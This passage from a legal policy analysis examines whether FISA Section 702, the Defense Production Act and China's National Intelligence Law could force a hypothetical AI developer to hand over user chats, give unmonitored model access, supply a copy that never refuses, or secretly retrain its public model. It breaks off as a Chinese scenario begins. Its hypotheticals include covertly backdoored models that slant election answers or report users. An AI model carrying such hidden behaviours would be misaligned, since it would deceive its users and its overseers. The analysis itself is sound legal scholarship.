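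Defenders of the amendment can cite the administration's promise to use the new definition narrowly and a statement from the Senate Intelligence Committee, which Senator Warner placed in the record on May 2, 2024. According to the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), Congress intended the same limit, and the government planned to approach an "extremely small" number of such companies. The Justice Department had promised to give Congress a classified list of them and to report every six months on how it applied the definition.

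If the government keeps to this, the new category will cover an AI developer only if it offers the same kind of service. But the statement is not part of the law, and Warner filed it almost two weeks after the president signed the bill. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts generally don't enforce even a "sense of Congress" clause that legislators have voted into an act, though it may influence how they interpret the rest. A committee's explanation, printed afterwards, presumably has less weight. Legislators could use the six-monthly reports to detect a broader use, but Larkfield isn't allowed to see those reports, so it couldn't rely on them.

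Warner's committee tried to write the limit into law with a proposal that would have let the government use the new category only against companies offering the service described in the redacted opinions. Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, published the text and said in its headline that the provision's scope had been narrowed but remained classified. The group objected that the public still wouldn't know which businesses had to comply.

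That headline was premature. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported in December 2024 that the compromise defence bill had left out the fix after senators who favoured broad surveillance worked behind the scenes to defeat it. The version of Section 702 in force in March 2026 contained no such limit. Any narrowing therefore depends on the executive's promise, the committee's statement and the classified list.

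The failed proposal would also have required the government, before collecting anything from a company in the new category, to tell the surveillance court what equipment it would access, how, and what form of assistance it wanted. The court could then have modified the directive or set it aside. An unusual request, such as one to alter a model, would have come before a judge even if the company had been willing to comply. Under current law, the company generally has to challenge a directive to have a court review it.

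### How far "assistance" could stretch

Suppose Larkfield has received a valid directive for a user in another country. The agency can certainly ask for copies of his new conversations as they arrive. Larkfield might have to write software to send them, but this is ordinary surveillance. The agency might also ask it to keep conversations that the user deletes, or to switch off a privacy feature on his account. These requests require changes to the system, but only to collect what he would have typed anyway.

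Changing how the assistant behaves towards him would be a bigger step. The agency might want the model to steer a conversation towards his contacts, or to suggest that he upload a particular document. Government lawyers could call this assistance "necessary to accomplish the acquisition". Larkfield could reply that FISA authorises the government to collect communications, not to provoke new ones, and that a manipulated assistant is no longer the service the user signed up for. Larkfield seems to have the better argument, but the statute doesn't explicitly settle the matter.

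An American appeals court faced a similar problem in *In re the Application of the United States*, decided in 2003. The FBI wanted to listen to conversations inside a car through its built-in emergency phone system. The FBI relied on the criminal wiretap law, whose assistance clause closely resembles FISA's. The clause covers a landlord, custodian "or other person", and requires "a minimum of interference" with the service. The court agreed that such an order could bind the company that ran the system, but rejected this one because the driver couldn't use the emergency service properly while the FBI was listening.

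This precedent protects Larkfield less than the result suggests. The company in that case won because its customer would have lost a service he was paying for. The ruling did not establish that the government may never turn a product against its owner. If a hidden change left Larkfield's assistant working normally, Larkfield would need a different objection.

Secret rulings make the limits harder to know. In *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection*, the intelligence director's office said the surveillance court had approved a "highly sensitive technique" under Section 702. The court heard from an outside adviser and considered whether the government would be obtaining the information from a provider or with its assistance. The government changed its procedures to address problems the court and the adviser raised. This is some evidence that the judges take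 the word "assistance" seriously. But the technique is still secret, so a developer can't tell whether the court's interpretation would help or hurt its case.

The more basic problem with the access demand is that FISA governs how the government acquires communications, while an agency that wants to run Larkfield's model without limits or monitoring mostly wants to analyse material it already has. The government can demand only "facilities" that the surveillance itself needs, even if the word could be read to include a model and the computers it runs on. As a narrow exception, officials could perhaps make Larkfield use its own model to find a target's messages if they were scattered among millions of records. Larkfield would then run that search on its own systems, without handing over the model.

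The milder demand, for a private copy of the model modified never to refuse, has the same problem. Such a copy would help the agency write surveillance software or profile people, but removing the refusals would not collect anyone's messages.

Retraining the public model would be even harder to justify. A secret loyalty that slants answers about an election collects no information, so it has no connection to surveillance law. A hidden behaviour that reported suspicious conversations to the agency would be closer to surveillance, but it would have to inspect the conversations of millions of people, including Americans, whom Section 702 forbids the government to target. Congress has also banned "abouts" collection, in which an agency gathers messages that mention a target but were not sent to or from the target. A model that searched everyone's chats for mentions of particular people would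 probably break that rule.

No public ruling decides whether retraining a model could count as assistance, apparently because nobody has litigated the question publicly. The text of these statutes, however, gives little support to the critics' claim that the government can order work on a model, and much more to their claim about users' data.

### After the lapse

The lapse on June 12, 2026, removed all of Title VII of FISA, including Section 702 and the definition of a provider. The House had just rejected a last attempt at an extension. Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026) reported that Republicans had been close to a bipartisan deal until President Trump chose Bill Pulte to lead the intelligence director's office. Pulte was a mortgage official and Trump loyalist, and Sledge described Democratic support for the law collapsing after his appointment.

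Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, because the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March. The court's order was still unpublished in early December.

Axios warned that a lapse would leave telecommunications companies in immediate legal uncertainty. The Congressional Research Service found it fairly clear that companies that comply keep their immunity and that those that object can still challenge a directive. When an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the surveillance court held under similar transition rules that old directives remained binding. It is less obvious whether officials could now send a directive to a company that had never received one. The authorisation survives, which suggests that they could, but the rules refer to directives already "issued".

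In November, the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA wrote to Congress asking it to restore and extend Section 702. Officials say that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under the authority, according to Michigan Public (2026). Supporters hoped to attach the extension to the annual defence bill, but as of November 18 it was still undecided whether the bill would include it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups wrote to Congress on November 12 to oppose that route, saying it would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure" to add the extension without proper debate and a vote.

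Most of the argument is about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The FBI's own count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Defenders can cite the fall as proof that internal controls work, but it doesn't resolve the complaint that FBI agents used a tool that failed to log searches. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that a warrant rule would not protect foreign users of American chat assistants. The rule also wouldn't change what the government can make a company do, because it applies after the company has handed over the data.

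The definition of a provider matters more to Larkfield, and the bills differ on it. H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 unchanged, including the 2024 definition. S. 3893 would narrow the definition and require warrants. EPIC, a privacy research and advocacy group, has also asked Congress to revise the definition.

If Congress passes nothing by March, the government would return to individual orders. It could hardly obtain several hundred thousand of those a year, so far fewer foreign users would be at risk. But the range of companies that might have to help would not shrink, because the repeal left in place the clause that lets a judge direct any "other specified person" to provide technical assistance.

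## Whether the Defense Production Act can force a developer to supply or retrain a model

Officials who wanted work done on a model would probably turn to the Defense Production Act (DPA), because it concerns goods and services, while the surveillance statutes concern messages and records. Congress passed the DPA early in the Korean War to give the military priority over civilian buyers for metals and factory time. Presidents have since used it for vaccines, minerals and natural gas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

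### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Title I of the Act contains its main powers to compel action. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can require a company to perform a contract ahead of its other work if he considers the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can also require anyone he finds capable of the work to accept the contract, in order to secure that priority. A further clause lets him allocate materials, services and facilities.

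A rated order is a contract or order that a company must accept and put ahead of other work. Suppose the agency and a supermarket chain both want a large block of capacity on Larkfield's API in the same week. If the agency has placed a rated order, Larkfield must serve it before the supermarket. The agency gets the same product as other customers, only sooner. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the power to place rated orders the Act's workhorse in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). Defence buyers use this power regularly, including for software and IT services, and nobody seriously disputes it.

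The power to compel acceptance matters when Larkfield doesn't want the customer at all. Because the president may require acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", Larkfield could argue that Congress only wanted to stop companies from avoiding priority orders by declining them, and didn't mean to push companies into new lines of work. The clause also excludes employment contracts, so the president couldn't use this power to stop Larkfield's engineers from resigning to avoid the work.

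Allocation lets officials decide who gets a limited supply. During the Korean War they divided aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers, and during the coronavirus pandemic they steered medical supplies and test kits to domestic needs. The nearest equivalent at Larkfield would be computing. The president might reserve part of its data centre for the agency. But the clause is much broader than rationing, because it covers services as well as materials and lets the president allocate them "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate.

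Officials have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had few chances to define its limits. Rozenshtein relies here on James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who described the allocation language as the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching."

The required finding of scarcity and hardship probably helps Larkfield less than it appears to. Before the president controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting the military's needs would otherwise cause civilians appreciable hardship. A model is hard to call scarce because copying it costs almost nothing, although the chips that run it could be scarce. The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a limit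 on Title I as a whole, but the statute ties it to general distribution, and an order to one company for its own model might not count as that.

### Refusing an order

Commerce Department rules let a company reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment, or if the company doesn't supply the item or perform the service (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). It may also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. If it has sold some in that period, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of its production, that it sold.

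The own-use rule could matter a good deal to an AI developer. Suppose Larkfield's safety team keeps a version of the model that never refuses requests, to measure what the model could do if misused. If the agency asked for that version, Larkfield could decline because it has never sold that version. Its case would be much weaker if it had licensed the version to a defence contractor last year.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which places rated orders in disasters, summarizes the test for contractors by saying that a business must accept a rated order if it normally sells the material or service and can meet the delivery terms. These limits protect companies less than they seem to, because the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order that the rules would otherwise let it reject.

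A company that willfully disobeys an order under the Act commits a crime. The maximum penalties under 50 U.S.C. § 4513 are a $10,000 fine and one year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the executive who signed the refusal could be imprisoned. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

Complying is much less risky, because section 4557 shields a company from damages or penalties that result from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Larkfield could invoke this against the supermarket chain whose requests it delayed. It might try the same defence against users who sued over a model it had secretly altered, though a court might hesitate to stretch a rule about displaced customers that far. A company that doubts an order is lawful therefore has a reason to obey it before challenging it.

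### The power to ask questions

The best-known use of the Act on AI relied on a different part of it, Title VII, which lets the president obtain information from any person if he needs it to administer or enforce the Act. In 2023 President Biden used Title VII to order developers of very capable models to report on their training activities, their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of safety tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. President Trump later revoked the order.

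Biden's 2023 order required developers to give officials information about their models but did not let officials use or change one. Rozenshtein thinks this precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act has nothing to do with AI, but that a power to ask for test results is a poor basis for claiming that the government can change the model. Republicans attacked even the reporting rule as overreach.

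Title VII is also the part of the Act that comes closest to covering the data demand. The agency would have to explain how six months of one person's conversations would help it administer a law about industrial supply, and it is hard to see how it could. A question about how many users Larkfield serves, or how much spare computing capacity it has, would fit the power far better.

### The February 2026 ultimatum

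Anthropic had sold Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that prohibited its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum giving the department 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to all its AI contracts. That language was incompatible with Anthropic's restrictions.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and threatened to use the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted them for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work.

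Anthropic refused, and the government responded with the supply chain designation. Officials had threatened to use the DPA but never invoked it, so the dispute produced no ruling on whether Title I can override a developer's limits.

Hegseth may not have needed a ruling. Rozenshtein, writing the day after the meeting, thought the legal uncertainty might be the point, since a credible threat can change a company's behaviour without a court ever examining it. Baker had said something similar about the Act in general: "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage." In this case it wasn't sufficient. The two threats were also hard to reconcile, because an order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defence, while the designation treated its maker as a danger to national defence.

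### The same model without contractual limits

Hegseth might have wanted Claude as it was, without the contract terms that restricted its use, or he might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the restrictions from the model itself. Rozenshtein considered the first more likely. He analysed the two separately because the Act's text is clearer about existing products than new ones.

For the first demand, the government can argue that deleting a contract clause leaves Claude's weights and abilities unchanged, so the Pentagon would be buying an existing product on different terms. Officials could rely on the priority power, but a company may reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, so they would need the Commerce Department to override that rule. Or they could use the allocation power and treat the removal of the restrictions as one of the "conditions" the president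 may set.

Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of what it sells. Nobody can buy Claude without them, so an order for an unrestricted Claude would be for a product that doesn't exist. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed that the question is open but thought the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favoured the government.

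Anthropic's practice would count for a lot. The company had already relaxed some limits for government customers, which makes it harder to argue that the limits define the product. But it had never waived the two restrictions at issue in February, and a seller that negotiates some terms can still refuse others to every customer.

The agency wants access to Larkfield's model without usage limits, which look like terms of sale, and without monitoring, which Larkfield carries out itself. Turning off monitoring for one customer takes a little engineering, and a court might well see it as a change to the existing service rather than a new one. Larkfield has a better objection if the agency asks for a copy of the weights to run on its own machines, because Larkfield sells answers from a model and has never sold the model itself. A developer that already installs its models on other customers' hardware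 couldn't make that argument.

On balance, the Act gives the access demand a plausible legal basis, unlike NSLs or FISA. The government would have a fair chance of winning in court over contract terms and a lower chance over the weights.

### A retrained model

An order to retrain is harder to defend, since a model with its safety training removed looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein found one argument for the government in the Act's text, which defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. Officials could describe retraining Claude as that kind of development.

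The government has taken a broad view of its powers under the Act before. Baker noted that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security thought the government could make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make, even though FEMA's guidance to contractors refers to what a business normally sells. In March 2020 President Trump directed officials to use the Act to make the carmaker General Motors accept orders for ventilators. General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a medical company and did not fight the order, so the case doesn't show whether a court would allow such an order.

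Baker himself thought the text did not go that far. If Congress had wanted to force companies to supply unfamiliar products, he wrote, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." His reading is consistent with the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before accepting that an old or ambiguous statute gives the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein cites the Supreme Court's recent decision against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs as an example.

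The doctrine may not help a developer as much as it helped the importers who paid those tariffs. Congress plainly meant the DPA to let presidents direct private companies, so a judge couldn't call compulsion itself a surprise. A developer would have to argue more narrowly that Congress authorised some compulsion, but not orders to redesign a product against the maker's judgement. That argument gets stronger the less a demand resembles priority access to a product already on sale.

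A developer could also rely on the First Amendment, which generally stops the government from making people express views they reject. If choosing how a model answers is an editorial decision, then forcing Anthropic to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance might be compelled speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression. But several justices doubted how far that principle extends, and scholars disagree over whether training a model is expression. Developers would probably do better to make their statutory arguments first and use this one as a fallback.

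### What the Apple dispute can and can't settle

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt to make Apple unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI had a warrant for one attacker's phone but couldn't get past the passcode. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's protections against repeated guesses. Apple refused in an open letter to its customers and argued in court that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The FBI then found someone else who could open the phone and dropped the request, so no higher court decided the question.

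A magistrate judge in New York ruled for Apple in a separate case. He concluded that the government wanted him to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer." Retraining a model is similar because the government again asks a company to build a weaker version of its own product, using skills and access that outsiders lack.

But the analogy fails on the point that decided the New York case, because the DPA expressly empowers the government to make companies produce things. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders they need to do their work but gives the government no such power of its own. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would start from a stronger legal position against an AI developer, but that judges might still refuse to stretch the DPA to cover a product "fundamentally at odds" with what the company makes.

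Apple also had a judge involved from the start. An agency can send a rated order without anyone's approval, so Larkfield would have to start the lawsuit itself. Bullock expected a company in this position to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. That might be soon enough to protect a company from a long retraining project. It wouldn't help if the company had already handed over the weights, because a judge can order an agency to delete its copy but can't easily check that it did.

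Finally, the FBI wanted to open particular phones, whereas a copy of Larkfield's model that never refuses would not be limited to a particular use. Larkfield would also have no warrant showing how the agency planned to use the copy.

The secret loyalty is the hardest demand to fit under the Act. A rated order normally supplies something to a buyer, but here Larkfield would deliver the altered model to the public, which hadn't ordered it. The president would also have to connect the order to national defence, which the Act defines to include military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, though he has wide discretion over what promotes those aims. A lawyer could perhaps draft an order for a model that secretly reported attempts to sabotage power stations. An order for slanted answers about an election is much harder to imagine, and an agency that wanted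 those answers would have little reason to put the request in a document that a judge might read.

### Where secrecy would come from

Title I has no gag rule like those in the surveillance statutes. A rated order is a kind of government purchase, and companies ordinarily discuss their customers if the contract allows it. Trump announced the General Motors order on the day he signed it, and news outlets reported the threat to Anthropic within hours. To keep a DPA order secret, officials would have to rely on something other than Title I.

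The Act's confidentiality rule mainly protects companies. Officials must keep information they gather under Title VII confidential in most cases, and the maximum fine for breaking the rule is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. A developer can therefore report its training methods without worrying that a rival will read them. The public may not see the reports either, but the rule doesn't seem to stop a company from announcing that it received a request.

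An agency could write a confidentiality clause into the rated order, as commercial contracts often do. Since the president can allocate services on conditions he chooses, he might argue that secrecy is one of those conditions and that a company commits a crime if it wilfully breaks it. Larkfield would reply that a general power over supply doesn't include a power to ban speech, particularly speech about the government. Larkfield's argument would probably be stronger, because Congress wrote detailed secrecy rules into other statutes but not this one. But someone at Larkfield would have to risk prosecution, or ask a judge first, to test it.

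Classification is a more serious possibility. The government can classify information about work that companies do for it, sometimes including the fact that a contract exists, and people who disclose it can go to prison. A company normally joins this system voluntarily, by signing a security agreement and having employees apply for clearances. If Larkfield had never done classified work, officials couldn't give secret instructions to engineers without clearances. They would have to persuade the company to join or send an order it could disclose. It appears unsettled whether an agency could use a rated order to make a company seek clearances.

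A developer that works on classified systems, as OpenAI does, has given up much of this protection. Officials could attach a rated order to an existing classified contract, change what the company must provide and tell only the people cleared for that project, so the company's safeguards team might never hear of it. Defence contracts routinely carry priority ratings, so the rating alone would attract no attention. The company could still sue, but it would have to file the sensitive parts under seal.

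That route works well for the access demand and almost as well for the private copy without refusals, because both can stay inside a classified programme throughout. It works poorly for the public model, because too many people without clearances build, test and use it.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 adds little to the government's power to compel secret help. It lets the patent office withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure might harm national security. Breaking such an order is a crime. But the orders arise from patent applications, and Larkfield could use a training method without patenting it. If it did apply for a patent, a secrecy order would cover how the method works, but not the fact that an agency had demanded a modified model.

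Some features of the Act also make secrecy harder. A company that needs outside supplies to fill a rated order generally has to pass the rating on to its suppliers, so if Larkfield rented extra computing for a retraining run, the cloud company would learn that the rental was for a priority order. The Defense Production Act Committee, a group of senior officials, must also report to Congress every year on how agencies use Title I, but this is a weak safeguard. The Congressional Research Service found that the committee had never carried out some of its original duties, and no president ever appointed the executive director required by a 2009 law. The annual report could also mention an order to an AI developer without explaining what the developer had to change.

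### Reform and expiry

Representative Warren Davidson and four colleagues from both parties introduced a rewrite of the Act on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. The bill, *H.R. 7688* (2026), would renew the Act until September 30, 2031, and let the president use Title I's priority powers only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

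If this had been law in February, Hegseth would have needed to cite an emergency. That limit is real but not very firm, because presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and often leave them in force for years. The bill would also forbid officials to use the Title VII information power to obtain sensitive personal information, which would rule out an already unlikely basis for the data demand. It would raise the fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000 and create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI. A new dashboard would list every action agencies took under the Act, which could make orders harder to keep secret, depending on who could read the dashboard and what officials left out.

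None of the changes to Title I that the Congressional Research Service describes would settle whether a company must supply a product it doesn't sell, so a developer ordered to retrain a model could still argue that it doesn't have to.

In June 2026 Davidson proposed adding his whole bill to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Representative Gary Palmer's much shorter alternative, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have extended the existing Act to 2031 without reforming it. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

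Congress has instead kept the Act alive through a series of short extensions. The Act lapsed in October 2025, and a law passed that November revived it until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The next defence act extended it to September 30, according to the service's 2026 report of the same title. A stopgap spending law then changed the expiry date in the U.S. Code to December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the House cleared that law by 370 votes to 48 on September 1, and the president signed it the next day. Title I was therefore still in force in early December.

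Another short extension of the DPA looked possible. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on December 3 that Senate leaders were preparing to combine a new stopgap with the defence bill. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) described a likely stopgap into February or March, with the White House reportedly suggesting March 31. The September law had extended the DPA, and the new one could do the same.

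If Congress missed the deadline, the president would lose his Title I powers until it renewed them, as he did for several weeks in 2025. Some military orders might stay in force, because the Commerce Department's rules also draw on the Selective Service Act. The liability shield does not expire, so a developer that had already obeyed an order would still be protected from lawsuits.

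## What China's National Intelligence Law requires of AI companies

It is much harder for a company to argue that a demand falls outside China's National Intelligence Law than outside the American statutes. The Chinese law requires organizations to help with intelligence work, but it doesn't define that work or list the kinds of help officials can require.

The legislature passed the law in June 2017 after three and a half weeks of public discussion. According to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, the amended version in force dates from April 27, 2018. It still has 32 articles and lets intelligence agencies require help.

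### The duty and its limits

Article 7 imposes a general duty on every organization and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law," in the translation used in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017). They must also protect any secrets they know about that work. Article 14 gives intelligence agencies the power to require whatever support is "necessary".

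The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) gives this power to the state security organs, the intelligence units of the police, and military intelligence. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper that Canada's intelligence service published, notes that nobody outside the Central Military Commission directs military intelligence.

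Other articles let officers with approval and the right papers enter restricted premises, question people, and read or take files. Officers can also use or requisition a company's vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment there if necessary. Afterwards they must return what they took and pay for any losses.

The law's main limits are in Article 8, which requires agencies to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organizations. Officers may not abuse their powers or leak trade secrets or personal information. But the law doesn't require a judge's approval or a named target, and it sets no time limit on requests, so a company's lawyers would have little basis for judging whether a request is lawful.

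Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks a warning, up to 15 days' detention or, if the obstruction amounts to a crime, prosecution. Officials can also recommend that the person's employer dismiss or discipline them. The penalties for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work are much the same. Neither provision sets a fine for the company, so the direct threat is to the engineer or executive who refuses, though it's unclear whether refusing counts as obstruction. As Tanner noticed, the law doesn't distinguish obstructing officers from failing to help them.

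### Laws that bind an AI company more directly

The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. A company that runs a chat assistant on its own servers is a network operator. The duty was Article 28 of the 2016 text, and most commentary still cites that number, but the legislature renumbered the articles when it amended the law in October 2025. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is an English translation of the amended text.

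The Data Security Law of 2021 applies most directly to demands for data. It lets the same agencies obtain data for national security or criminal investigations after "strict" internal approval, and it requires organizations to cooperate. A company that refuses can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $74,000). That would be a small sum for a large developer, but the law also allows smaller fines on the managers responsible.

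The same law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. American Security Project's *US Firms and China Data Regime* (2025) describes this as a ban on giving such data to any foreign entity, which goes further than the law's text. Even the narrower ban would make it hard for a foreign court to get records of what a Chinese developer had given the police.

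The Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature passed in 2014 and revised in 2023, requires internet companies to assist investigations into spying. According to China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), espionage now includes illegally providing "any other document, data, material or article" related to national security, as well as state secrets. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a US agency, warned companies that this definition could cover ordinary business activities. The law could therefore discourage employees from speaking out, for example by showing a foreign researcher evidence of a secret demand.

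The State Secrets Law, last revised in 2024, also requires network operators to help investigate leaks, and to stop and report any they find on their own services. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a Swedish brief on what the intelligence law means for companies, highlights a new category of "work secrets", which covers sensitive official material below the level of a state secret. The rule on work secrets, which contains the wording about adverse effects, requires official bodies to protect such material. The American Security Project appears to have misread this rule when it claims that companies must immediately disclose to the Communist Party any technology or data that could have an "adverse impact" on the state.

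### Defence or offence

Tanner, a specialist in Chinese policing and security law, argued that the National Intelligence Law marked a shift from "defense" to "offense". The earlier Counter-Espionage Law required citizens and companies to prevent and stop spying against China, while the new law required them to help China's agencies gather intelligence. The new law's purposes are broad enough to cover almost any national interest, including economic and social development.

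A draft from May 2017 named "enterprises" and social "groups" among those who had to help, but the final text refers only to organizations, official organs and citizens. Tanner thought the change might bring companies little relief. A company is an organization on any ordinary reading, and officers could also approach its employees as individual citizens.

Gu Bin, a scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, took the opposite view in the *Financial Times*, writing that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. In *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024), Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, doubted that Article 7 was ever meant to make people take an active part in gathering information. The article has no penalty of its own, since the law punishes only obstruction. Daum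 thought the best indication of what "intelligence work" means was Article 11, which requires agencies to collect information about acts endangering China's security that foreign groups commit, direct or collude in.

On Daum's reading, an agency could ask a developer about a user it suspected of working for a foreign spy service, but it would have weaker legal grounds for demanding the chats of a trade official in Jakarta. However, Article 11 lists what agencies must collect and doesn't clearly bar them from collecting anything else. Article 2 describes intelligence as a reference for major national decisions, and a foreign government's negotiating position would fit that description. The text seems to support Tanner's reading at least as well as Daum's.

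The 2017 law may also have changed less than the attention from both sides suggests. According to China Justice Observer, the National Security Law of 2015 already required citizens and organizations to give "necessary support and assistance" to state security, police and military bodies, and to keep confidential any state secrets they learned.

### The opinion written for Huawei

Governments first had to interpret the law when deciding whether to let Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, build their mobile networks. In May 2018 Huawei gave the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. Yang (2019) summarised the opinion's main claims in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* and asked other lawyers about them.

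Zhong Lun mainly argued that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor (a hidden route into a system), and that Huawei therefore had no duty to build one. Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called this argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Zhong Lun replied that the law does not compel "malicious activities", and that a backdoor would violate the constitution's protection of privacy.

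Zhong Lun also argued that the law protects a company's legitimate interests, and that counter-espionage powers can be used only for clear and specific goals. Yang countered that companies routinely receive demands for data that go against their customers' interests, and that China has interpreted national security broadly enough to investigate NGO workers and Chinese employees of foreign media.

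The opinion had some outside support. Clifford Chance, a London law firm, called it a sound analysis but was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. According to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, the firm also warned readers not to treat its review as a legal opinion on the subject. Sinopsis added that Zhong Lun's managing partner was a deputy Party secretary, which is a reason for caution about Zhong Lun's independence but doesn't make its reading wrong. According to the blog post *Huawei*, Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei.

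Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, thought the opinion gave too much weight to the law's wording. "Chinese courts do not operate as a check on the state," he told Reynolds in *US Legal Expert*. He argued that a legal limit protects a company very little if nobody can enforce it against the security services. He also pointed out that the opinion did not address what provincial and local governments might demand, and that officials can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecution.

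The FCC sided with Clarke. Its order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) found the law broad enough to compel Huawei to help with espionage, and noted that Huawei's own legal expert had left political realities out of his opinion. But the commission was deciding whether American subsidies should pay for Huawei's equipment, so a serious risk was enough. It wrote that the law would support its decision even if a more benign interpretation were possible. The order is therefore better evidence of how American officials assess the risk than of how Chinese officials use the law.

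Daum reads the text more narrowly than Clarke but reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the police or state security, whatever Article 7 was meant to do. If they are right, the law's exact meaning matters less than the state's wider power over companies, and a better-drafted statute would not protect a developer much.

Hawes (2022), a law academic in Sydney, argues that private Chinese companies have largely co-opted their internal Communist Party committees to serve their own commercial interests, and that Huawei's management controls the company. His argument is a good reason not to treat every Chinese company as a branch of the state. But a company that runs its own business from day to day can still obey when state security officers make a request.

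### Companies and users outside China

Many Chinese AI companies have foreign users, and some have foreign subsidiaries. Zhong Lun claimed that the law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad. A Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs said in 2019 that China asks its companies to obey local law when they operate overseas.

The law's text contains no territorial limit. Article 10 allows intelligence work at home and abroad. The FCC cites a Swedish law firm, Mannheimer Swartling, which noticed that other Chinese security laws contain territorial wording that this one lacks. The firm thought the law could apply to a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries, though it was reading an English translation literally rather than interpreting the law as a Chinese court would.

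Who controls an AI company probably matters more than where it operates. Clarke told Reynolds that a parent company in China must obey the authorities and that a wholly owned subsidiary must obey its parent. A Singapore subsidiary that stored its users' chats in Singapore would gain some protection if engineers in China could not access its servers, but very little if the same engineers ran both companies' systems.

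The law can also affect American companies with employees in China. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for US firms in China to assist intelligence efforts. An American developer's employees there could receive a secret demand without anyone at headquarters knowing.

### Larkfield in Shanghai

Suppose Larkfield were a Shanghai company and the agency making the three demands were China's Ministry of State Security.

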